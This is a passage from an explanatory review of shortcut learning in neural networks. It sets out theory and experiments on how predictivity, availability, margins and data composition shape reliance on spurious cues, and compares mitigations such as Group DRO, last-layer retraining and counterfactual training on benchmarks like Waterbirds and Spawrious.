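Other researchers looked for a more general rule. In a 2020 study of *simplicity bias*, Harshay Shah and colleagues proved that, in the setting they analysed, a neural network learns a linear function before a nonlinear one, during its first pass through the training data. A linear feature is one that a weighted sum of the inputs can pick out. In the same year, Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen found that some networks relied on a linear feature even though a nonlinear one predicted the label better. When two features predicted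 the label equally well, the networks usually favoured the one that was easier to read off from the untrained network.

Simplicity bias describes the beginning of training. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that it does not explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. It also does not explain which feature a network learns when both are linear, as snow and body shape were in the two-number example.

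### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues separated two properties that earlier studies had often mixed together. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training set. *Availability* is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input. They generated artificial data so that they could vary one without the other.

Each example starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of y·μ. The larger μ is, the more often the number has the same sign as the label, and the share of cases in which it does is the feature's predictivity. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 throughout, and the shortcut's ranged from just above 0.5 up to 0.9. The model never receives the hidden numbers themselves.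 It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions in the 100-dimensional space. The ratio α_s/α_c sets how strongly the shortcut is amplified relative to the core feature. Amplifying a feature adds no information about the label, because a classifier could simply use a smaller weight, but it makes the feature more available.

An ideal classifier would use both features to some extent, so it would be wrong to count every use of the shortcut as a fault. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85 and the correlation the researchers chose between the hidden numbers, the best rule gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. To measure departures from the best rule, they gave each model 900 probes laid out on a grid, including many on which the two features disagree. A model's reliance on the shortcut is

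reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

where n is the number of probes and ŷ is the model's answer, coded as 1 or 0. A model that follows only the shortcut scores +1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1. The *shortcut bias* is the model's reliance minus that of the ideal classifier.

The main model was an eight-layer network trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, it relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. In one illustrated case, the shortcut bias was 0.53. Each result is an average over ten runs, so the choice of random seed is unlikely to explain it.

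The network's design also mattered. Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and usually passes them through an *activation function*, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without activation functions, a network of any depth can compute only a weighted sum of its original inputs. Hermann and colleagues found that such linear networks had little shortcut bias, but that one hidden layer with an activation function was enough to produce a clear bias. When the shortcut was amplified by a factor of 64, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones trained on the same data.

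The researchers also derived the effect mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ increases with its predictivity. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so amplifying the less predictive feature by a little more than 1.24 would make the network more sensitive to it. The derivation is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size, because it uses several approximations and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity they analyse.

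To test whether this also holds for images, they drew a circle and a square in each one and coloured them according to the two hidden numbers. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape. When the shortcut shape covered four times as many pixels as the other, the network showed a shortcut bias even where the smaller shape was more predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, so this could explain why networks use them so readily.

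They tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land and water. The bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background matched the label more often in training, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Accuracy rose again when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or turned the background grey. None of these changes affected how often the background matched the label, so the background's appearance must have made the difference.

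Activation functions also affect what a model learns from text. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained over 6,000 small language models and changed little besides these functions. A common smooth function did better on ordinary language and code, while the sharper function that replaces negatives with zero did better on mathematics. The experiments measured how well the models learned but didn't test for shortcuts, so they support only the broader claim that the same data can suit one design better than another.

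### A perfect feature that training neglects

Puli and colleagues examined a harder case for anyone who blames the data. They made a dataset in which one feature gives the right answer every time, and then showed that ordinary training relies on a worse one. Each example consists of a label y, again +1 or −1, and a list of 300 numbers:

x = [10·z, y, δ]

The first number is the shortcut z, multiplied by 10 to make it more available. The shortcut equals the label y in 90% of the training examples and −y in the rest. The second number is y itself, so a classifier that uses only this number never makes a mistake. The other 298 numbers, δ, are random noise unrelated to the label.

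The researchers trained a logistic regression, the same kind of linear classifier as in the wolf-and-husky experiment, on 1,000 such examples. They tested it on 1,000 new examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier got 100% of the training examples right but under 40% of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of new examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label, and on about 30% of those in which the shortcut disagreed. Its training error was close to zero, so training had not stopped too early or got stuck.

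The classifier had learned the shortcut for the majority of the training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. To see why training would favour this over a single perfect feature, we need the *margin*, which is the classifier's weighted sum multiplied by the true label:

m = y·(w·x)

A positive margin means the answer is right, and a larger one means the classifier is more confident in it. Logistic regression is trained to reduce the *log-loss*, log(1 + e^−m), on every example, where m is the margin. This loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights even after every answer is right. Earlier mathematical work had established that when a linear classifier can get every example right, the proportions between the weights approach those of the *max-margin* solution. That solution is the set of weights with the smallest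 sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

A simplified case with one exception among the 1,000 examples shows how a classifier can learn the shortcut instead of the perfect feature. A classifier that uses only the perfect feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its weights have a length of 1. Another classifier could put a weight of 0.2 on the shortcut, which has a size of 10. This gives the 999 ordinary examples a margin of 2 and the exception a margin of −2. The classifier can then correct the exception by adding weights that match that example's noise. All 298 noise values push the exception's margin in the same direction, so noise weights with a length of only about 0.17 raise it by 3, to the required 1. On the other examples the noise values mostly cancel, and the margins typically move by about 0.17 either way. Together, the shortcut and noise weights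 have a length of about 0.26, roughly a quarter of the length required when using only the perfect feature. On a new exception, with different noise, the classifier is confidently wrong.

With more exceptions the noise weights have to fit more examples at once, and the saving shrinks. Puli and colleagues prove a general version. If n is the number of examples, k the number of exceptions, d the number of inputs and B the amplification of the shortcut, the max-margin classifier almost certainly relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when n is large enough and

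k < n/10, d ≥ C1·k·log(3n), B > C2·√(d/k)

The theorem does not give values for the constants C1 and C2, so it cannot be used to calculate how many exceptions would protect a particular dataset. A classifier that meets these conditions does no better than chance on new exceptions. Many researchers had attributed shortcuts to models having more weights than training examples, but the result also covers cases with fewer weights than examples, so shortcuts can arise without that excess.

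This seems to contradict the finding of Hermann and colleagues that linear models are nearly free of shortcut bias. Two differences between the experiments probably explain why. Hermann and colleagues trained their models on squared error, which for data like theirs has a single best set of weights that compensates for any amplification. Their inputs also contained only the two features, so the models had no separate noise they could use to memorise exceptions.

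### Equal margins

Since the perfect feature has the same size in every example, a classifier that uses it alone has the same margin on every example. Puli and colleagues prove that, when there are more examples than inputs, no other linear classifier has equal margins on their data. Using the shortcut would make the margins of ordinary examples and exceptions differ, and with so many examples, random noise could not even them out exactly. A method that steers training towards equal margins should therefore lead the classifier to the perfect feature.

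They tried four losses that discourage margins from growing beyond some point. One of them, which other researchers had already proposed for a different reason, is

log(1 + e^−m) + λ·m²

The second term adds a penalty that grows with the margin, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In tests, neural networks trained on the artificial data did worse than chance with ordinary training and reached 100% accuracy with the new losses.

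The gain was smaller on real tasks. The researchers measured *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut feature where it does worst. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the shortcut is mentions of particular groups of people. Each pair of results below compares ordinary training with the range over the four losses. For the first pair, the researchers chose the training settings using validation examples marked by shortcut. For the second, they used only the ordinary labels.

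| Dataset | Ordinary, shortcuts marked | New losses, shortcuts marked | Ordinary, labels only | New losses, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every new loss did better than ordinary training on every dataset, using the same training photographs and comments, which is direct evidence that the method matters. But the figures are averages of only two runs, and even the best models misclassified at least 17% of the worst group. Changing the settings of ordinary training also made a large difference. On CelebA, adjusting the size of each training step and the penalty on large weights moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that the better settings worked because they happened to keep margins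 from growing.

### How rare can the exceptions be?

Theoretical work from 2026 suggests that margins are only part of the explanation. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained with squared error on data that form clusters, where the large clusters share the shortcut and the small ones contain the exceptions. In a simple version, where the centres of the clusters lie in unrelated directions, the weight that the network gives to a cluster's direction has the size

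w = π·r / (V + π·r²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the examples, r is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average spread of the examples around their centres. When V is 0, the weight is 1/r, whatever the cluster's share. If r is 1 and V is 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. Gradient descent also learns the directions of large clusters faster.

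Lim and colleagues argue that the imbalance can persist when a loss controls the margins, and that the max-margin tendency therefore cannot be the only major cause. This is compatible with the theorem about equal margins, which relies on a feature with no spread. When the examples of each kind vary, a linear classifier usually can't give them all the same margin. The formula also describes the best linear function for the whole distribution, however training reaches it, so in this case the composition of the data and the limits of a linear model are enough to favour the shortcut.

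LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a network that has to learn a rule that is harder to learn than a weighted sum. The label depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, have different signs. Neither input predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label except in a share λ of cases, and the remaining inputs are noise. They trained a network with one hidden layer by *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD, which estimates each adjustment from a batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. They drew fresh examples for every batch, so the network never saw an exception often enough to memorise it.

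The shortcut's weight grows exponentially from the start, while the combination of the other two inputs begins far behind. The network soon gets most examples right with confidence, and those examples then contribute very little to further adjustments, so it learns the core feature more slowly. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if exceptions become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions. This happens even with enough training data to have learned the core feature if there had been no shortcut.

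When exceptions keep a fixed share, the outlook is better. The shortcut's weight stops growing once the network's confidence in it matches its reliability, which for 5% exceptions means 95% confidence. The exceptions are then still producing errors, and these errors leave room for the core feature to grow. In an idealised calculation for a single unit of the network, the core feature grows at a rate of

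2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ)

Reducing the exceptions from 10% to 1% cuts this rate to about a quarter. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, the core feature overtook the shortcut, although other units of the network kept responding to the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary, and they have a full proof only for the case where the exceptions almost disappear. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a different approximation and finds a similar order of learning. Its theorem shows that the model learns the shortcut faster at first when the shortcut is both frequent and stronger than the core feature.

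Batch size may also affect which cue is learned. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, conclude that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours shortcuts, whereas SGD with small batches favours core features. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, and adding noise to the images increased it. The theory assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two features, which is a large part of what needs explaining. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learned the shortcut by SGD, which seems to contradict the theory, but they used batches of 5,000 in their simulations and their proof requires large ones, so their training was probably closer to using the whole dataset than to the small batches that Li and colleagues recommend.

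### Is it the data or the method?

One can argue that the data are at fault because they make the cue useful. If snow were not associated with wolves, no training method would gain anything by using it. On this view, a model that learns the shortcut has done what it was trained to do, and whoever collected the examples should be criticized. The opposing argument is that the same data also contained a better cue. If two methods are given the same photographs and only one ends up relying on snow, it is odd to blame the photographs for the difference.

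The first argument is right when the core feature is imperfect and the shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution, as with the 2,000 selected photographs. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink carried information from the doctors' examination that the image of the skin might not contain, so a model with the best possible score on that distribution had to use it. A different inductive bias could remove the reliance on ink only by lowering accuracy on the held-out test set.

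The second argument is stronger when the core feature is perfect and the training set includes exceptions to the shortcut. The data are then enough to identify the right rule, and a method that relies on the shortcut uses them poorly. The data still matter, because the theorem of Puli and colleagues applies only when the exceptions are few. Collecting more photographs in the same way can also help here, though it could not for the 2,000. If the number of inputs stays the same while the number of exceptions grows with the dataset, the condition d ≥ C1·k·log(3n) eventually fails, because there is no longer enough noise to memorise all the exceptions easily.

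When the shortcut and the core feature coincide in every training example, the data do not distinguish between the two rules, so inductive bias alone decides which is learned. This case supports neither side, because the method had no evidence to ignore. Preferring equal margins would not help either. If every wolf stands on snow and no husky does, a classifier that uses only snow can have the same margin on every photograph, and so can one that uses only the animal.

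### Snow in an early layer

The 20 photographs of the wolf-and-husky experiment belong to this last case, so they alone do not explain why the classifier relied on snow. A likely reason is that it used an early layer of Inception. Snow covers a large part of a picture and is bright throughout, so it affects many of the early measurements in the same direction, and a weighted sum can pick it up easily. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, snow is highly available. A wolf's shape is an arrangement of edges that changes with the animal's pose and its place in the frame, and a logistic regression on an early layer cannot combine the measurements in the ways needed to recognise it. The classifier could have used the colour of the fur or some accidental detail of the 20 pictures, but hardly the shape of the body.

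Later layers combine these measurements into more complex ones, so using their outputs would have made the animal a more available cue. The classifier might still have relied on the background. In one experiment with birds, Hermann and colleagues froze a network already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer. The earlier training helped, but the classifiers still relied on the background when it was clear and informative. They relied more on the bird when it was larger or the background was noisier.

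## How much does a model change when its training data are changed?

Researchers can measure how much the data matter by training the same network several times with the same procedure, varying how reliable a cue is each time. The wolf-and-husky experiment did not include this comparison. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) made it on a large scale, using a cue that people can hardly see.

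### A cue in the compression

JPEG compression leaves traces in a photograph that depend on the quality level and on how the program stores colour. Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 quality levels with two colour settings to get 22 kinds of compression. They assigned one kind at random to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and recompressed all the training images. With probability p, an image got the compression assigned to its class, and otherwise it got one of the 22 at random. At p = 0, compression gives no information about the class. At p = 1, it narrows the choice to about 45 classes, so a network still has to learn something about the objects.

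They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each version and examined its *representation*, the numbers that a network computes from an input before its final decision layer. They measured how accurately a simple classifier could tell from these numbers which compression an image had. They also measured how much compression interfered with recognising objects. For this, they identified each test image by finding the labelled images with the most similar representations, under two arrangements. In one, the test image shared its compression only with images of its own class. In the other, it shared its compression only with images of different classes. The interference is the gap between the two accuracies:

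Δ = |A(own class shares the compression) − A(other classes share it)|

A network that ignored compression would have Δ = 0.

Both measures rose with p. At p = 0, the simple classifier identified the compression little better than chance. As the correlation grew, it also got better at identifying resizing, camera make and lens aperture, although the researchers had not tied any of these to the classes.

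Object recognition accuracy on the original test images hardly changed when the correlation was weak, but it fell significantly when it was strong. When the researchers recompressed the test images by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose as the correlation got stronger.

This is strong evidence that the data caused the change, because the pictures, labels, network and training procedure were otherwise the same. Two vision transformers, which have a different design, behaved the same way. So did ResNet-50 when the researchers tied the classes to image size instead of compression.

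Most of these correlations were much stronger than natural ones. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was roughly p in the experimental datasets but only 0.047 for class and compression in the original ImageNet. Even so, compression was easier to recover from a network trained on the original images than from one trained at p = 0. The natural correlation may explain this. Another possible explanation is that at p = 0 every class appears in all 22 kinds of compression, which could itself teach a network to ignore compression.

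### Choosing photographs by camera

Stojnić and colleagues also tested data selection directly, by choosing which images to train on without altering any. Re-LAION-2B is a collection of web images with captions, and about 40 million of the images still have a record of the camera settings. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that some settings are more common in some topics than in others. Photographs of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

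Three training sets contained 6.4 million images each. The first was a uniform sample, which kept the natural association between topics and camera settings (Cramér's V of 0.255). The second had a stronger association (0.396) because it included only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. The third had a weaker one (0.166) because the topics were evened out within each combination. A separate ResNet-50 was trained on each set to match images with their captions.

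To measure interference, the researchers had each network search for a picture of the same thing taken with a different type of camera, such as a smartphone instead of a digital camera. The wrong candidates came either from the same type of camera as the original picture or from a different type. Which type they came from made the most difference to the network trained on the set with the strongest association, and usually the least to the one trained on the set with the weakest. Training on the set with the weakest association also gave the best object recognition. Choosing images this way could have changed other properties of the sets, though the researchers found that the mix of topics stayed broadly similar.

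### Adding exceptions

Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land and water, is one of the most widely used benchmarks for shortcuts. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Its 4,795 training images show 3,498 land birds on land, 1,057 water birds on water, 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land, so the background matches the bird in 95% of them. The test set has 5,794 images and, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out, a different balance of groups from the training set.

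Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made versions of Waterbirds with different shares of exceptions. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy. For the last column, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

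| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Raising the share of exceptions from zero to 5% increased worst-group accuracy on ordinary images by 35 points, and raising it from 5% to 50% added another 18. The first few exceptions therefore improved accuracy far more than later ones did, which fits the theoretical results on rare exceptions.

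Discarding images can have a similar effect. Kirichenko and colleagues cite results for ordinary training on a random subset with equal numbers from all four groups. The smallest group has 56 images, so the subset contains at most 224. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training on all 4,795 images. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because validation images with labelled backgrounds were used to choose the settings for the smaller run but not for the full one.

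### Equal numbers of every breed

Balancing the classes is not enough to prevent a shortcut. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains 152,064 pictures, made with an image generator, of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, with an equal number of each breed. In one of the hard versions, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training data and 87% in another are in a jungle. Dachshunds are mostly on mountains, Labradors in snow and corgis in the desert. The rest of each breed are on a beach. In the test images, all the bulldogs are on mountains, and the other breeds have also switched backgrounds.

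A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored 71.3% on this test, while every method in the study scored 98–99% on new images from the training distribution. Many errors followed the background, such as bulldogs on mountains being classified as dachshunds. The beach pictures show that a dachshund need not be on a mountain, but no training picture shows another breed on one.

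Another version ties pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In the training images, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and in snow, while Labradors and corgis appear only on mountains and in deserts. Snow doesn't distinguish a bulldog from a dachshund, but it rules out the other two breeds. When the pairs swapped backgrounds in the test, accuracy was 58.7%.

The share of exceptions does not fully predict these results. Lynch and colleagues made three datasets of the paired kind with the same proportions, changing only which breeds appeared with which backgrounds. Accuracy was 83.8% on the easy dataset and 53.1% on the medium one, which was harder for this network than the one labelled "hard". They offer no theoretical explanation for the difference. They chose the combinations partly by how poorly models performed on them after ordinary training, so the scores are not typical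 of datasets with these proportions.

### Variety without exceptions

Even when no training example contradicts the shortcut, the variety of the examples can affect whether a model learns it. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied this in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each training sequence is a string of symbols in which a special trigger symbol appears twice. The model has to predict the symbol after the second trigger by copying the one after the first.

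Each training sequence consists of ℓ irrelevant symbols, a trigger, the symbol to be copied, another ℓ irrelevant symbols, and a second trigger. The correct answer is therefore always in the middle of the sequence. A model can find the earlier trigger and copy the next symbol, a mechanism called an *induction head*, or it can copy from the middle. Both rules give the right answer on every training sequence. If the two stretches of irrelevant symbols differ in length, only the induction head is reliable.

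Kawata and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how varied the lengths are. If q_ℓ is the share of sequences with length ℓ, their measure is

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ)

R is 1 when there is a single length and about 0.27 when lengths from 3 to 8 appear in equal shares. The model learns the induction head and handles unequal stretches when R is low enough, but fails on some of them when R is too high. Each length teaches the model a separate link between two positions, so varied lengths divide the positional signal into many weak links. However, every sequence with the same trigger strengthens the same link between that trigger and the symbol after it. More trigger symbols weaken those links, so the lengths have to be more varied.

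The proof covers a one-layer model trained with a single large step for each of its two sets of weights. In experiments, three-layer models with ordinary training showed a similar but more gradual change. The result qualifies the idea that inductive bias alone decides which rule a model learns when two rules fit every example, because the composition of the data can also change which one training produces.

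### The same data with different training

Changing the training procedure also changes how much a model relies on a cue. On the original ImageNet, Stojnić and colleagues added random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey during training. Interference from JPEG compression fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, and interference from the type of camera fell from 3.5 to 1.6. Object recognition accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 77.3%. The method requires no new photographs and no knowledge of which cue goes with which class, though one could call it a change to the data, since the network sees altered images.

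Lynch and colleagues compared six training methods on Spawrious. Averaged over all six versions of the dataset, ordinary training of a ResNet-50 scored 70.2%, and the best method, CORAL, scored 77.5%. CORAL penalises a network if its representations have different averages or spreads in the two parts of the training data. The choice of network mattered about as much, since ordinary training of the smaller ResNet-18 scored 63.1%. The best method for ResNet-18 was MMD-AAE, with 71.9%, but on ResNet-50 it did no better than ordinary training.

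*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) claims a sharper contrast between two learners given the same data. The data were sentences in invented words, in which objects with the same name always had the same shape but varied in colour and texture. A statistical model designed to find such regularities detected this one. Small language models matched every familiar name to its shape but scored about 51% on unfamiliar names, where guessing scores 50%. Cacioli blames the learning method. As the test is described, however, the models had to choose which of two shapes belonged to a name that never occurred in training. Unless the question included an example, no learner could do better than guess, so the result is weak evidence against the method.

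### Training in stages

A network first trained on data in which a cue is useless might keep ignoring that cue later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* by laying textures over CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own texture, and the researchers varied how often a photograph carried the texture of its class. They then tested two networks on photographs with the texture of another class.

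Networks trained on images in which the texture matched the object 10% of the time, which is chance, recognised 30.5% of the objects and gave the texture's class in 6.8% of cases. Those trained with a 75% match recognised 8.8% of the objects and gave the texture's class in 74.7% of cases. The researchers then trained the networks further on images in which the texture was a highly reliable cue. After one pass, even the networks with the best start recognised only 4.7% of the objects and gave the texture's class in 82.7% of cases. After 48 passes, every network gave the texture's class in every case.

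So the benefit of good early data did not last. In this experiment the most recent data mattered more, although the paper's title stresses early training. The severity of the damage also depended on the network's design. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, a texture perfectly predicted the digit early in training. When the cues later conflicted, a small convolutional network had 3.2% accuracy, while a small attention-based network had 48.0%.

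### What a network encodes and what it uses

Kirichenko and colleagues tried roughly the opposite order, training on biased data and then retraining only the last layer on balanced data. They had noticed that networks often learn more about the birds than their answers reflect. The network trained without exceptions scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94.0% once the backgrounds were grey. It could recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on its answers.

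A network *encodes* a feature if a simple classifier can recover the feature from the network's representation, and *uses* it if changing the feature changes the network's answers. Encoding and use can change separately. In the experiment with camera settings, for instance, the stronger association consistently increased interference, but the results for recovering the settings from the representation were inconclusive.

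Last-layer retraining relies on this difference. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network normally on all the biased data, then replaced its last layer with a logistic regression fitted to the network's representation of a small set of images in which all four groups were equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Only the last layer changed, so the network's failures on rare groups came largely from how it weighted features it had already learned.

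The biased bird pictures may not account for all of those features, because the network had first been trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, an easy cue, and the bottom half showed something harder that always determined the label. When the top half always matched the label too, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. A new classifier using the networks' representations could still identify the bottom half well when it showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks. When the top half didn't match the label in 1% of the training images, a new classifier could identify all three kinds of bottom half almost as well as with a network trained without the shortcut.

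The final classifier alone can also introduce a shortcut. Park and colleagues took seven fixed representations, most of them from networks trained on other data, and fitted only a final classifier to the textured photographs. When the texture matched the object in 10% of these photographs, the classifiers recognised 56.9% of objects carrying a conflicting texture. They still recognised 44.9% when the texture matched in 75% of the photographs, but only 11.4% when it matched in all of them, so most of the loss came when the last exceptions were removed.

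Changing the training data changed much more of the network than its last layer. Stojnić and colleagues found that compression was easy to recover from the early layers of their networks, whichever data they had used. In the deeper layers, it became harder to recover when the network was trained on the original ImageNet, but easier when class and compression were strongly correlated in the training data.

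Retraining the last layer is also less effective at reducing a model's reliance on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture, and it classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with their original textures removed raised this to 34.0%. An earlier study that trained the whole network on such images reached 81.4%.

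Later tests support last-layer retraining but also show its limits. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, a 2022 follow-up by Izmailov and others found that ordinary training produced representations about as good as those from specialised methods. However, balancing the groups does not help when the make-up of one group changes between training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that last-layer retraining lost much of its worst-group accuracy on coloured digits when the rare group changed in this way.

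### Training for the worst group

*Group DRO*, the method that Sagawa and colleagues proposed along with Waterbirds, keeps all the training images but changes what training minimises. In the average loss that ordinary training minimises, the 56 water birds on land count for about 1%. If L_g is the average loss in group g, Group DRO instead minimises

max_g L_g

In practice, the method repeatedly gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. This requires someone to label the background of every training image.

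Just Train Twice (JTT) needs fewer group labels. It trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, since these are likely to be exceptions to the shortcut. The table shows worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2022, some taken from earlier papers. CelebA is the hair-colour task described earlier, with gender as the shortcut.

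| Method | Images with the shortcut marked | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| JTT | validation images, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Equal-sized groups | training and validation images | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | training and validation images | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation images, for training and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |

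These gains in worst-group accuracy came with a drop in average accuracy. On Waterbirds, the average, weighted by the training distribution, fell from 98.1% with ordinary training to 93.5% with Group DRO and 94.2% with last-layer retraining. A drop is expected if the background helps on that distribution. Alternative loss functions can also improve worst-group accuracy, but those described earlier gained less on Waterbirds.

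Group-based training can be ineffective when some images lack group labels. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), Group DRO reached 83% accuracy on the rare groups of Waterbirds when every training image had its background labeled. When only some were labeled, it did no better than ordinary training, which reached 60%. Small groups also cause problems, because giving more weight to the 56 water birds on land gives more weight to any accidental features of those birds. The 2025 study of changes within groups found that most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species in the rare group shifted. One method's accuracy fell by about 34.7%.

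Reweighting also cannot add groups that are missing from the training data, such as bulldogs on mountains in the paired version of Spawrious. Group DRO could compare only the two parts of the training data, and it scored 60.9% on the hard paired dataset, about two points more than ordinary training.

### Altered copies of the training images

*Counterfactual* examples are altered versions of real ones, such as the same bird on another background. They can supply a group that the training data lack, but swapping backgrounds requires separating the bird from its surroundings. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on ImageNet photographs with randomly swapped backgrounds. This improved its accuracy on images of that kind and on objects placed in front of paintings.

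Removing the backgrounds is less effective than swapping them. In the Waterbirds experiment, the network trained on grey backgrounds scored 75.2% on ordinary test images, compared with 91.9% for the one trained on balanced backgrounds. The first network had probably learned to recognize the birds well enough but not to ignore scenery, which its training images lacked.

Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, generated counterfactuals without marking any backgrounds. They changed each image as little as possible until a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, while keeping the image plausible for that class. Then they trained a new network on the altered images with the new labels. Because the labels were random, they no longer correlated with the original backgrounds, and the network had to learn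 from the alterations.

On Waterbirds, this method gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 65.0% for ordinary training in the same study. Alterations made without the plausibility requirement gave between 56.6% and 63.0%. The method is still much less accurate on the worst group than methods that use marked backgrounds, and Sadiku and colleagues claim no advantage over ordinary training on their other dataset, which has large dogs outdoors and small dogs indoors. The alterations also depend on the first classifier, so they can be only as informative as what it has learned. Published worst-group figures for ordinary training on Waterbirds range from about 60% to 75%, so comparisons between studies are not very informative.

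In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) described the cue in words instead of marking it on individual images. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, using extra loss terms that separate the description of the cue from the name of the class. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23% higher than with ordinary training for one version of CLIP and 32% higher for another, at the same average accuracy. Software can suggest cues by checking where accuracy drops when an object is absent, but a person still has to judge whether the model should ignore a cue such as water for boats or yellow for taxis.

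## Which working systems have relied on cues from their datasets?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted a cue to see whether a model would use it. Cues that came with the data have also misled models built for practical tasks, most of them in medicine. Nearly all the well-documented cases involve research models that no clinic was using. The classifiers that relied on rulers in photographs of skin lesions or a watermark on pictures of horses were also research models. These cases show that models with good test scores have relied on misleading cues, but not how often systems in daily use do so.

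### Tumour grade and mutations

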